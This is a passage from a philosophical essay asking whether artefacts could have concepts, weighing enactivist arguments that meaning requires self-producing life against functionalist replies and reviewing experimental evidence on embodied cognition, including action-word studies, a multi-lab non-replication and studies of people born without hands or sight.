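2. So something is at stake for it, namely its own existence.
3. Because something is at stake, events matter to it as good or bad for its continuing.
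4. Things can mean something to a system only if they matter to it.
5. Nothing matters to a system that doesn't have to keep itself going.
6. So nothing means anything to a system that doesn't have to keep itself going.

The first three steps explain how things could matter to an organism. They leave open whether things could matter to something else in some other way, so the case against machines depends on the fifth step.

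Jonas defended that step with the example of a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, but an organism has to keep going, Jonas wrote, "because to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke add that designers can't remove this difference by giving a machine a signal for its needs. They discuss a robot with one input for hunger and another for thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think calling it thirsty is at best a metaphor, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning.

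They also admit that their conclusion doesn't follow by strict logic. Precarious existence seems to them the right sort of basis for a meaningful perspective, and they want readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a reasonable way to defend a hypothesis about organisms, but a weak way to defend the fifth step, since a coherent theory can still overlook other ways for things to matter.

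### The missing step to concepts

Even if the argument succeeds, it falls well short of accounting for concepts. Sugar means something to a bacterium in the sense that it is good for the bacterium, whereas the concept FLY means something in the sense that it lets a person think about flies, truly or falsely. Froese and Ziemke adapt from Thompson five steps from life to mind, the last of which equates sense-making with cognition. By that standard a bacterium is cognitive, but it can't recombine anything and so fails the Generality Constraint, which means that being alive is not enough for having concepts.

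Someone who thinks life is necessary for concepts needs the further premise that a system can have concepts only if things matter to it. That premise isn't obvious. The concept PRIME NUMBER has no bearing on anyone's survival, and people can think about primes without caring about them.

One defence of the premise appeals to relevance. A person with a thousand concepts can form an enormous number of thoughts, nearly all of them pointless, and what she cares about leads her to the few worth having. Parthemore's account of salience suggests something similar. But a chess program also picks out a few promising moves from a huge number, and it doesn't seem to care about any of them. So picking out relevant thoughts requires some way of ranking possibilities, but the claim that this ranking must depend on concern needs further argument.

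A more promising defence is that concepts must belong to a thinker. Endogenous control requires a thinker to exercise it, and an organism distinguishes itself from everything else by producing itself. Barandiaran and Almendros had trouble finding any such individual in a language model. This defence gives a reason to include self-production in a theory of concepts, but it doesn't show that self-production is the only way to be an individual.

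### A definition that names no material

Parthemore and Whitby relied on autopoiesis when they concluded that an artefact could be alive. The definition they took from Maturana and Varela, which Parthemore and Whitby quote in full, describes a machine organised as a network of processes that produce components. The components have to do two things:

- By interacting, they continually regenerate the network that produced them.
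- They make the machine a distinct unit in the space in which they exist.

A living cell is the standard example. Its metabolism builds the membrane, which keeps the chemicals involved in metabolism from drifting apart. By contrast, the cars a factory makes don't rebuild the factory. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll drew a similar contrast between a watch and a newt. A watchmaker has to make the hands, springs and wheels before putting them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and grows its own organs.

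The definition of autopoiesis specifies no material, since Maturana and Varela held that a machine's organisation is "independent of the properties of its components which can be any". In practice the material matters, because the components must be able to produce one another. But the definition doesn't require them to be molecules, so it is unclear whether patterns in a computer could count. Thompson applies the term only to molecular systems.

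Varela came to think that people were using the word "autopoiesis" too loosely, for instance about social institutions, and introduced a broader notion of autonomy. An autonomous system is a network of processes that depend on one another for their existence and together form a unit, whatever they consist of. Varela applied this notion to nervous and immune systems as well as cells. Froese and Ziemke call it constitutive autonomy and add that it must be precarious, meaning that each process would stop or run down without the support of the others. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

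So the requirement enactivists now defend isn't quite life in the biologist's sense. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2025) argues that an autonomous agent need not itself be alive, citing groups of people and people combined with devices that help them think. These examples do little to support the case for a purely artificial agent, because on Tomczyk's account the living members make the autonomy possible. But Tomczyk also suggests that if anyone builds an autonomous system, it will work just like an organism without being biologically alive.

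### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either produces itself or doesn't. Di Paolo pointed out that this makes it a poor basis for meaning. If survival is the only standard, everything that doesn't kill a cell is equally good for it, and an event that does kill it leaves no cell for the event to be bad for. A living cell could then never be doing badly or need more than it already has.

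Suppose a cell survives as long as its store of fuel stays above zero, and it has two units left. If the store is falling by half a unit a minute, the cell has four minutes to live. If the store is rising, the cell is in no danger. The cell is still producing itself in both cases, so autopoiesis alone doesn't distinguish them. An adaptive cell responds to the difference, perhaps by swimming elsewhere when its store is falling.

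Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to regulate its own state and its relation to its surroundings in view of a possible breakdown. A cell, for example, has to register whether it is nearing the limit of what it can survive, and act to turn back. It can do this by monitoring itself, so it doesn't need a picture of the outside world. Froese and Ziemke conclude that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. They don't claim that these are sufficient for being an agent, and they expect the list of requirements to grow.

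The limit also has to be the system's own. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a looser definition of cognition, which would cover a robot that moves around on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke imagine that the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half. By the looser definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. This is a good objection to letting observers choose the standard, but it doesn't show that self-preservation is the only standard a system could have for itself.

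### Four artificial candidates

Applying these conditions to artefacts gives different results for different kinds. The bacterium is there for comparison.

| System | Does it produce its own parts? | Would it run down without its own activity? | Does it act to avoid breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated cell | Only in the simulation | Only in the simulation | Not in the simplest models |
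| Battery-seeking robot | No | No, it just stops | It can, by a standard its designers set |
| Software agent that pays for its computing | No | Partly, since it stops but its files remain | It can |
| Synthetic chemical cell | Yes, if it works as intended | Yes | Not necessarily |

In Bourgine and Stewart's mathematical model, a very simple simulated cell repairs its own membrane. Small molecules pass into the cell through the membrane, whose inner surface helps them join in pairs. Pieces of membrane decay and leave holes, and a pair that hits a hole turns into new membrane and plugs it. If the hole is too big, pairs may escape before they can repair it. The membrane therefore makes possible the material that maintains it. Froese and Ziemke accept this as a model of constitutive autonomy, but the cell has no way of adapting. In a related simulation by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki,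 the cell drifts towards food because its membrane breaks and heals more often on the side facing away from the food. Rounder cells reach the food faster, but none of the cells regulates its own shape to take advantage of this.

A robot that looks for an electrical socket doesn't need one to continue existing. If it doesn't find one, it stops, and it is still the same robot when somebody recharges it. EcoBot-II seems closer to being alive, because it powers itself with microbes that digest plant and animal matter. The microbes are alive and can die, but the robot doesn't produce itself, and its builders describe the arrangement as a symbiosis between robot and microbes.

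Such robots can still be adaptive in a weaker sense. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce simulated robots that moved towards lights and whose artificial neurons kept their firing rates within set limits. When a neuron went outside the limits, its connections changed until it was back inside. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them steer away from the lights. This pushed neurons outside their limits, their connections changed, and some of the robots eventually learned to approach the lights again. They also recovered from other disruptions they had never met before. But Di Paolo's program had imposed the limits, and a network could also have brought its neurons back within them without the robot ever returning to the lights.

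The software agent is harder to classify. A program could sell translations online and use the money to rent the computers it runs on. If it couldn't pay, the hosting company would shut it down. Unlike agents that lose only simulated power, this one would have real bills, and it could respond adaptively by taking on more work or switching to cheaper hardware when its balance fell. Still, it wouldn't produce any of its parts. A person who buys lunch turns it into her own muscle and blood, whereas the program would pay other people to maintain machines that would exist without it.

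The program is also only partly precarious. Its files don't decay when it stops earning, and someone could run them again years later. Yet its earning and its computing depend on each other. Froese and Ziemke notice a similar loop in a robot that has to forage to feed its microbes. If such a robot ever supported itself completely, they think, the autonomous system would be the self-sustaining pattern of foraging and energy production, not the robot. By the same reasoning, the translation business might be a better candidate for autonomy than the program that runs it. Froese and Ziemke say that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract domain, so their theory doesn't settle this case.

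A synthetic chemical cell could meet the conditions for meaning, and being an artefact wouldn't count against it. If chemists mixed ingredients that formed a membrane around reactions that kept rebuilding it, the result would actually produce its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped. It might still lack adaptivity, and in 2009 Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that was both self-producing and adaptive. Even an adaptive cell would be roughly on a level with a bacterium, so the artefact that best meets the conditions for meaning is also the least likely to think conceptually.

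### Simulated rain and simulated arithmetic

A simulated cell seems to meet every part of the definition of autopoiesis except being an actual cell. The usual reason for not counting it as autopoietic is that a simulation of a process is generally not an instance of that process. A weather model that predicts rain doesn't get anything wet, and a simulated membrane doesn't hold any chemicals in. The membrane is a set of numbers that a programmer interprets as a membrane, and the computer would be in no danger if the numbers representing holes in it got larger.

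Functionalists point out that simulating a process sometimes means carrying it out. A computer that simulates someone adding two and three really does add them. So the objection works only if thinking is more like raining than like adding. Enactivists say it is, because they hold that thinking depends on a body's physical efforts to stay in existence. But this reason comes from the argument from life to meaning. Someone who rejects that argument can reject the objection too, so the objection isn't an independent reason to deny that computers think.

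Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later, so being able to stop and restart doesn't distinguish a simulation from every organism. The bacteria suspend their activity without ceasing to exist, which is hard to reconcile with Jonas's claim that being alive consists in keeping going. An enactivist could reply that a frozen bacterium is only potentially alive, or that it keeps the structure its earlier activity built. The second reply seems better, and it puts the emphasis on self-production instead of continuous activity.

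Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be an autonomous system. Froese and Ziemke leave the question open and treat simulations as tools for working out what a theory implies, like thought experiments too complicated to follow without a computer. They treat synthetic cells differently because these would be actual instances of self-production, not models of it.

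### Whether a program can have goals of its own

Jaeger (2023) is less cautious, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even if it controls a robot. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and that some can even rewrite their own rules, but objects that computers separate software from hardware in a way organisms don't. Engineers make this separation as complete as they can so that the same program will run on many machines. A program doesn't build the processor that runs it, whereas a cell uses its genes to make the enzymes it needs to read them. Those enzymes also have to fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that the genes don't specify.

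Jaeger also argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, so it either acts on somebody's behalf or doesn't act at all. This would apply to the translation program too, because a person decided that it should earn enough to cover its running costs. An organism's basic goal is to keep producing itself, and nobody gave it that goal.

Jaeger's contrast between cells and computers is accurate, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Functionalists say that a physical system might think by carrying out an algorithm, not that the algorithm itself, which is an abstract procedure, thinks. Animals didn't choose their goals either, so an outside origin can't disqualify a program's goals. Jaeger's better point is that an organism's goal is part of the activity that produces it, whereas the translation program would be the same program even if its owner gave it a different goal, such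 as losing money.

Jaeger also connects agency with ability, and says that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems. That now looks wrong, because language models routinely work out what someone meant by a vague request and often finish long tasks that nobody has specified in detail. Either these abilities don't require agency in Jaeger's sense, or some algorithms have it. Jaeger would have to choose the first option, and could still consistently claim that models aren't agents, but could no longer use limits on what machines can do as evidence for that claim.

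### Whether the argument smuggles in value

A different objection is that having to keep going does not imply having something at stake. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and would go out if it didn't. Hardly anyone thinks that going out is bad for the flame, so it seems that a process can sustain itself without caring whether it continues.

Enactivists answer that an adaptive cell builds its own boundary and acts to avoid dying, whereas a flame doesn't build its own wick or boundary and does nothing to avoid going out. But these are further facts about what the cell does, and the critic can still ask why the cell's death is bad for it and not just the point at which certain reactions stop. *Living systems* raises this objection from within the same tradition. It contrasts enactivism with the original theory of autopoiesis, which describes organisms in a strictly naturalistic way,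 and argues that the dynamics of organisms and environments don't justify the purposes enactivists read into them.

Barrett finds a related ambiguity. When enactivists define their norms explicitly, the norms only rule out whatever would destroy the system, yet enactivists also want adaptivity to enrich what matters to it. Norms that only rule out destruction could explain why a hungry person looks for food, but they don't explain why she prefers one novel to another, and much conceptual thought is about things of that kind.

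Froese and Ziemke can reply with an argument they find in von Uexküll. People know from their own experience that things matter to them, and they experience other animals as creatures with purposes. It is then reasonable to infer that a world matters to those animals too, and to look for the organisation responsible. This argument starts from value instead of deriving it from chemistry, so it avoids the charge of smuggling value in. But it is an inference from known cases, all of which have evolutionary histories and bodies made of cells as well as being alive. The inference alone can't establish which of these features a machine would need.

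### A thinker without a metabolism

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, then replace the rest of her body with machinery that never wears out. She no longer metabolises anything or repairs herself. She still wonders where flies go in winter, notices when she has made a mistake and asks her daughter what she thinks. If only self-producing things have concepts, she lost hers at some point during the surgery, although her abilities have not changed.

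Philosophers usually use the first half of this story to argue that silicon could support consciousness. Seth resists that conclusion in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be carbon-based. Seth repeats Block's reply that the story begs the question, because if consciousness does depend on living material, the woman's experience would change during the surgery whether or not she noticed.

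Seth also doubts that the surgery is possible. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by passing through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical pulses that neurons produce also protect them from damaging oxygen compounds. A neuron's work for the brain therefore overlaps with the work of keeping itself alive, and Seth thinks it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are.

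These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could make an exact silicon copy of a brain. They matter much less to whether a machine could have concepts, because a conceptual agent doesn't need a copy of a human brain. It has to recombine concepts and apply them for itself, and it might do so by quite different means. Seth's view is also about consciousness, which Seth distinguishes from intelligence, so it rules out concepts in lifeless machines only if concepts require consciousness. Parthemore and Whitby accept that they do, but Semler doesn't.

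The evidence from neurons is incomplete even as a case about consciousness. As *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out, it shows that brains have features beyond computation that could be essential to consciousness, but not that any of them is. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of, partly because researchers already combine evolved and engineered materials.

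Enactivists might hold that the woman with the artificial body keeps her concepts because she acquired them while she was alive. Life would then be necessary for acquiring concepts but not for having them, which leaves open whether a machine that copied her would have them too. Or enactivists might say that a lot is still at stake for her, since her friendships and projects could fail even if her body couldn't. This seems more natural, and it fits Barandiaran and Almendros's idea that habits can make someone an individual. But it means that concepts require a precarious way of life, and that metabolism is only one example of such precariousness. An enactivist who says this can no longer rule out a machine just because its body doesn't need to maintain itself.

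### Today's computers and all artefacts

Arguments that computers can't think can easily be mistaken for arguments that nothing people build could think. Wiese (2024) illustrates the difference in *Artificial consciousness*, which assumes that certain computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms but allows that an artefact might need "the right computations + X".

Wiese looks for a candidate for X in Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical description of systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Such systems tend to stay in a small range of probable states, as a human body stays close to 37 °C. A state's surprisal is a measure of how improbable it is. The penalty used in training language models has the same formula, but it applies to the next piece of text rather than to the system's own state. Keeping surprisal low is part of how an organism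 stays alive.

One can describe what happens inside such a system either as physical change or as a computation that updates probabilities about the outside world. The physical description determines the computation, but different physical systems can carry out the same computation. A computer might therefore run the right computation even though its parts don't affect one another in the right way. Neurons in a brain act on each other directly, but simulated neurons in a conventional computer don't, because a processor fetches numbers from a separate memory, changes them and puts them back. Wiese argues that a certain pattern of causes could distinguish replicating consciousness from simulating it. Conventional computers lack this pattern, but other artefacts could have it without being biological.

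Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by strength. Some are objections only to the claim that computation is enough for consciousness, and they leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious for other reasons. If others are right, building the right structure in a digital machine would be very hard, and if the strongest are right, it is impossible. Campero and colleagues point out that "enactivism" covers several objections. One is that no computation can capture how a conscious creature interacts with its surroundings. Another is that consciousness requires continuous quantities, which digital machines can only imitate. Enactivists may also mean that a conscious system needs the complexity of biological tissue, or that it has to be part of a living thing regardless of how it is organised.

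These distinctions are about consciousness, but they are just as useful for concepts. An objection to digital machines does not necessarily apply to other kinds of machine, and none of the main sceptics in this debate rules out every artefact.

| | Conventional computers | Other artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Froese and Ziemke | Existing programs and robots don't produce themselves | Self-production may be possible, most clearly in chemistry |
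| Jaeger | No algorithm can be an agent | General intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory |
| Seth | Consciousness is unlikely | It becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things |
| Wiese | They lack a property that may be necessary for consciousness | Some could have it |

Wiese would disagree with Froese and Ziemke about particular machines, though. Suppose engineers built a chip whose artificial neurons were physical devices that acted directly on one another, and it learned to reason about flies, lamps and winter. The chip might have the causal pattern Wiese describes. But it would do nothing to produce itself, so by Froese and Ziemke's standard nothing it reasoned about would mean anything to it.

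## Whether human concepts depend on the body

The arguments about life are mostly philosophical, but psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether people need their senses and muscles to think. They have scanned the brains of people reading words such as "kick", and studied people who lack a limb or a sense to see whether they also lack the corresponding concepts.

### Two hypotheses about KICK

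Reading about kicking can activate parts of the brain that control the legs. On the constitution hypothesis, this happens because sensorimotor processes are part of the concept KICK, so anyone who lost them would lose the concept, or some of it. On the spreading hypothesis, using the concept triggers these processes, but a person could lose them and keep the concept. Similarly, thinking about a lemon can make someone's mouth water, but a person with a dry mouth can still have the whole concept LEMON.

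Only the constitution hypothesis could count against a conceptual mind without a body. If activation merely spreads from KICK to the motor system, a mind with no motor system could still have KICK. Even the constitution hypothesis rules out such a mind only with two further assumptions. The first is that the sensorimotor part of a concept is essential to it, unlike a car's door, which the car can lose and still be a car. The second is that what is true of human concepts is true of concepts in general, which can't be taken for granted, since human hearts are made of muscle but a mechanical pump can do the same job.

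### Perceptual symbols, motor circuits and spreading activation

Barsalou's (1999) theory of perceptual symbols is the best-known version of the constitution hypothesis. In *Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures*, Barsalou (2023) explains it with apples. When someone picks up an apple and eats it, her brain goes through states of seeing, smelling, grasping, tasting and hearing it. Her memory stores some of these states, and as she attends to more apples, the memories become organised into information about apples in general. When she later thinks about apples, she reactivates the parts of this information that suit the situation. She might reactivate the sour taste when planning a pie, or the weight when about to juggle.

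The stored fragments are the perceptual symbols, and reactivating them is called simulation. Because people can recombine the fragments, they can think about a dragon without having seen one. More ambitiously, Barsalou extends the account to the concept TRUTH. Someone hears that there is a cup on the table, simulates the scene, looks at the table and notices that the two match. The experience of matching becomes part of the concept. This account is harder to apply to the truth that there is no largest prime number, which nobody can check by looking. But in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016), Barsalou rejects the reading that concepts consist only of sensory and motor states, and says that his group regards abstract representations as essential.

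Gallese and Lakoff made the stronger claim in 2005 that the motor circuits that control grasping also realise the concept GRASP and supply the meaning of "grasp", so the brain needs no separate concept elsewhere. They relied partly on mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. These cells are more general than any single movement, because they respond to grasping by anyone. But this doesn't show that the monkey can combine GRASP with other concepts, as the Generality Constraint requires.

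Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza defend the spreading hypothesis. They hold that a concept is an abstract symbol, in neither a sensory nor a motor format, connected to the systems for sensing and moving. Reading "kick" activates the symbol, and activation then spreads to the motor system. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021), Mahon and Caramazza allow that a concept without these connections could be "isolated" or "impoverished". This narrows the disagreement, because a defender of the constitution hypothesis might say that an impoverished concept has lost a part.

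### Action words in the scanner

Olaf Hauk and colleagues published the best-known imaging study in 2004. Participants read words for actions of the face, arm or leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each kind of word activated brain areas in or near those active when the participants moved the tongue, fingers or feet. Gallese and Lakoff would predict this result, but so would Mahon and Caramazza.

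Later findings fit the claim about GRASP less well. *Embodied Effects in Verb Processing and Learning* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that motor activation is weaker for "kick the ball" than for "kick" alone, and disappears for "kick the bucket". "Kick the ball" expresses the concept KICK, so if motor activity were the concept, one would expect plenty of it. The idiom proves little, since someone who uses it to say that a man has died isn't thinking about kicking. Ostarek and Bottini also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found consistent activity for action concepts in and around areas that process visual motion, but not in motor or premotor areas. *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) draws on another meta-analysis, in which the area most specific to action concepts was in the parietal lobe, behind the motor cortex.

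Newer studies compare the pattern of brain activity as well as its location. In *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity* (September 2026), Shibata, Takahashi and colleagues had people grip with high or low force and judge the intensity of actions described in sentences, to test whether the brain represents intensity the same way in both tasks. A shared pattern would link understanding to action more closely than activity in roughly the same place does. But a brain area that represents intensity of any kind, bodily or not, could also produce one. Scanning can show that a process accompanies a thought, but not whether the thought could occur without it.

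### The replication in 18 laboratories

The action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002, seemed to offer better evidence because it showed up in how people behaved. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. In one experiment, with 35 participants, answers were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving the hand towards the body after reading "Art handed you the pen". The effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9 per cent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

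Glenberg and Kaschak both took part in a much larger test. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, recruited 1,492 people in 18 laboratories and kept 1,278 after exclusions, mostly for high error rates. The participants heard the sentences through headphones while holding down a button, and the main measure was how long they took to let go of it. Before collecting data, the researchers declared that they would regard an effect below 2.5 per cent as negligible. The 903 native English speakers had these average times:

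| Action in the sentence | Answering towards the body | Answering away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The two matching conditions and the two mismatching conditions both average 1,935 milliseconds. With 95 per cent confidence, the effect in this group was no bigger than about half a per cent in either direction. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. The measurements were precise enough to rule out an effect anywhere near the original 9 per cent in this version of the task.

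Defenders of the effect have looked for explanations. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper, points out that in almost every laboratory the participants seemed to fall into two groups, one faster when sentence and movement matched and the other slower. It also calls the procedure complex, since people had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, add that the effect replicates when the sentence focuses on the action. These explanations may be right, but a theory that allows the motor system to speed some people up and slow others down must predict which people will be faster and which slower, or almost any result would fit it. Morey and colleagues conclude only that the result undermines evidence from tasks like this one, and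 they see no clear implications for other kinds.

Even a reliable effect wouldn't have distinguished constitution from spreading. Ostarek and Bottini make this point about a similar experiment, in which people who have just read about an eagle in the sky respond faster to a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than to one with its wings folded. They may have simulated the eagle visually, or they may have worked out in some abstract format that a flying eagle has its wings spread.

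In a meta-analysis of 37 studies of verbs, with 12,357 participants, Huang and colleagues found a small average effect of bodily involvement, about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.259). The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.011 to 0.508, so the effect could be close to zero. They report a p-value below 0.005, but the interval implies one of about 0.04, which is weaker evidence. For concrete verbs such as "kick", where a theory like Gallese and Lakoff's most clearly predicts an effect, the average was 0.218 and not statistically significant. The average for abstract verbs was larger, at 0.315. Huang and colleagues call the difference significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, so there may be no real difference.

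### Interfering with sensing and moving

Disrupting a process is a better way to find out whether it contributes to thinking. Ostarek and Bottini describe an experiment in which 198 people decided whether words named living things while they performed meaningless actions. The actions slowed their decisions more for words connected with a lot of motor experience. In a matching experiment, 205 people did a visual task with nonsense shapes instead, which interfered most with words for things people know mainly by sight. Visual noise, a display of meaningless shapes, also made people worse at saying whether a table is round but not at saying whether it is furniture.

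This interference from visual noise is the best evidence that sensorimotor activity contributes to thought. Nonsense shapes don't express any concept that could interfere, so the interference probably happens in the visual system itself. However, people slowed by the noise could still think about tables. The results fit Shea's account of concepts as labels, since visual noise could make it harder to look up a table's shape without damaging the label TABLE. Sensorimotor processes can therefore help human thought without being necessary for it, and they would have to be necessary to rule out a thinker that lacked them.

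### People who can't make the movement

Parkinson's disease damages brain circuits that control movement, and many studies have found that patients have trouble with action verbs. In some of these studies, the patients had no general cognitive impairment. But Ostarek and Bottini note that many of the studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in more than their connection with action. A more recent preregistered study with carefully controlled language materials found no special deficit for action language. *Predictive language comprehension in Parkinson's disease* describes another explanation, that the disease impairs attention and working memory, which people need to produce and understand verbs.

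Kemmerer, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs*, compared action verbs with other verbs instead of with nouns. They asked 10 patients, both on and off medication, and 10 healthy people to judge how similar verbs were in meaning, using four classes of action verbs and two classes of other verbs. The patients were about as accurate as the healthy participants but slower with both kinds of verb. Ten patients are too few to rule out a small deficit, but a theory that places the meaning of action verbs in the motor system predicts a large one.

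Some stroke patients who can no longer carry out actions properly still know what the actions are. This seems to show that action and knowledge of action depend on different systems. Ostarek and Bottini warn that such a patient might still be simulating the actions, relying on what they look like instead of how it feels to do them.

People born without hands provide a clearer test, because they have never had the motor skill. If GRASP consists of the circuits for grasping with the hands, they should lack the concept or have an odd version of it. Yet they understand and remember hand actions much as other people do, and when they watch someone act, they look ahead to where the hand is going. Several studies have found that when they judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the hand is in an awkward position, just as people with hands do. Researchers had taken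 that delay as a sign that people imagine moving their own hands into position.

People born without one or both hands typically take about a second longer than other people on the picture task, and one study found that people without hands had worse short-term memory for actions. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) found that people born without upper limbs recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else, but have more trouble when the display is reduced to a few moving points of light, so the motor system seems to help when there is little to see. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that at least two people with facial paralysis from birth recognised other people's expressions efficiently.

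These studies involve only a handful of people each, because the conditions are rare, but one person who understands grasping without ever having been able to grasp is enough to show that the ability isn't necessary. Motor circuits may still contribute to understanding in people who have them, and someone without hands may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Gallese and Lakoff could also say that people who have never been able to grasp have a different concept of grasping. But these people can reason about grasping, recognise it and talk about it with everyone else, so that reply would mean giving up the ordinary reasons for saying that two people share a concept.

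### What blind people know about colour

Colour is a better test than grasping of whether concepts need experience of the right kind, because people experience colour only by sight, whereas someone without hands has still seen people grasp things. Colour also provides real cases to compare with Rodogno's imagined blind woman.

Blind people's ratings of how similar colours are can produce the same colour wheel as sighted people's, with red nearer to orange than to green. They know that lemons all tend to be the same colour, whereas cars can be any colour. They know much less about what colours animals are, perhaps because sighted people's talk about animals is a poor guide to this and the information is rarely useful, unlike knowing that a green banana isn't ripe. People blind from an early age even share some associations that seem to depend on how colours look. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues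 (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that they also think red is heavier than yellow, though the tendency is weaker than in sighted people.

Brain imaging showed that when people judged how similar colours were, a visual area encoded the similarities in sighted people, while a temporal area related to language encoded them in blind people. This gives some reason to doubt that blind people generally think about colours by translating them into other sensations, although John Locke reported a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that simulation isn't strictly necessary for conceptual thought.

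That conclusion is reasonable for RED, but it doesn't extend to a thinker with no senses. The blind participants had bodies, could hear and touch, and learned colour words from people they talked to. Even if a person can do without any single sense, she may not be able to do without all of them, and no experiment has removed all of a person's sensory and motor experience at once. The results fit Chalmers's view that a thinker can learn a great deal about red from other people's words and still lack a full grasp of it.

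A patient with damage to the lower part of the left visual system shows that seeing colours isn't enough either. The patient saw colours normally and could say what colour an object typically has, but had great difficulty naming colours or matching a patch of colour to a grey picture of something that usually has that colour. Both tasks require separating the colour from the object, as does using RED to think about a car and then about the sky. Ostarek and Bottini suggest that this separation may depend on connections with language areas. If so, what makes RED a reusable concept isn't purely sensory.

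### Where the dispute stands

Friedrich and colleagues report that most researchers now accept a hybrid view, in which people use both sensorimotor and abstract formats, depending on the task. They also describe the field as in "gridlock". Its two main theories are perceptual symbols, from 1999, and Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor, from 1980. Different writers have cited the action-sentence effect as support for each of these theories and for a third. Friedrich and colleagues propose that, until there is better evidence, researchers keep only the claims that people represent concepts by simulating experiences and that they reuse concrete experiences to represent abstract things.

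*Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* (Cayol and Nazir, 2020) argues for a more definite compromise, in which sensory and motor regions help people model the situation a text describes but are not needed to understand its words. This would explain why people with damage to motor areas so often still understand verbs. It also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the effect was larger for verbs in phrases and sentences (0.345) than for verbs alone (0.188, not significant).

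The hybrid view doesn't rule out a conceptual mind without a body. If people can sometimes think in an abstract format alone, a machine might always think that way. Friedrich and colleagues would object that the machine's symbols had no grounding, but none of these experiments tests what grounding requires. They show which processes people use when they think, but not what makes those processes about anything.

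### Whether the results could count against an enactive theory

Enactivists can object to the whole debate, because the constitution and spreading hypotheses both treat a concept as something in the brain and disagree only about what it includes. If a concept is a way of dealing with the world, a brain scan could show only part of it, just as scanning a cyclist's brain would show only part of cycling. Most participants in the studies lay in a scanner or pressed buttons in response to isolated words, with nobody to talk to and nothing to handle.

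Van Elk, Slors and Bekkering (2010), in *Embodied Language Comprehension Requires an Enactivist Paradigm of Cognition*, develop this into a different reading of the data. They treat understanding language as knowing how to interact with other people in a shared world. They argue that when the word "kick" activates motor areas, the reader is using sensorimotor skills rather than consulting a stored representation of kicking. They also hold that understanding depends on context, which fits how motor activation varies from phrase to phrase. They think the question of whether this activation is necessary for understanding is a problem only for people who assume that concepts are representations.

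But even if the activation is a skill, we can still ask whether a person without that skill understands the word. People born without hands do understand "grasp". Van Elk and colleagues could answer that such a person has other relevant skills, such as following what someone is doing or asking someone to pick something up. Noë's account allows the same answer, because it holds that a person can exercise the same concept by perceiving, acting or judging. This answer is plausible, but the theory becomes harder to disprove as more skills are allowed to substitute for grasping.

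Whether these studies count against an enactive theory depends on how specific the theory is. They are strong evidence against any theory on which having the concept GRASP consists in being able to grasp, or having RED consists in knowing how red things look as one moves. They don't affect Parthemore's claim that concepts arise from an agent's interaction with its environment, or the claim that only living things have concepts, because every participant was alive and had a long history of such interaction. The findings about colour give some support to theories that trace concepts to shared practice, as Fuchs's does in part, because blind people learn about colours mainly through conversation. But they support conceptual role theory equally well, because blind people seem to learn largely how colours relate to one another and to other things.

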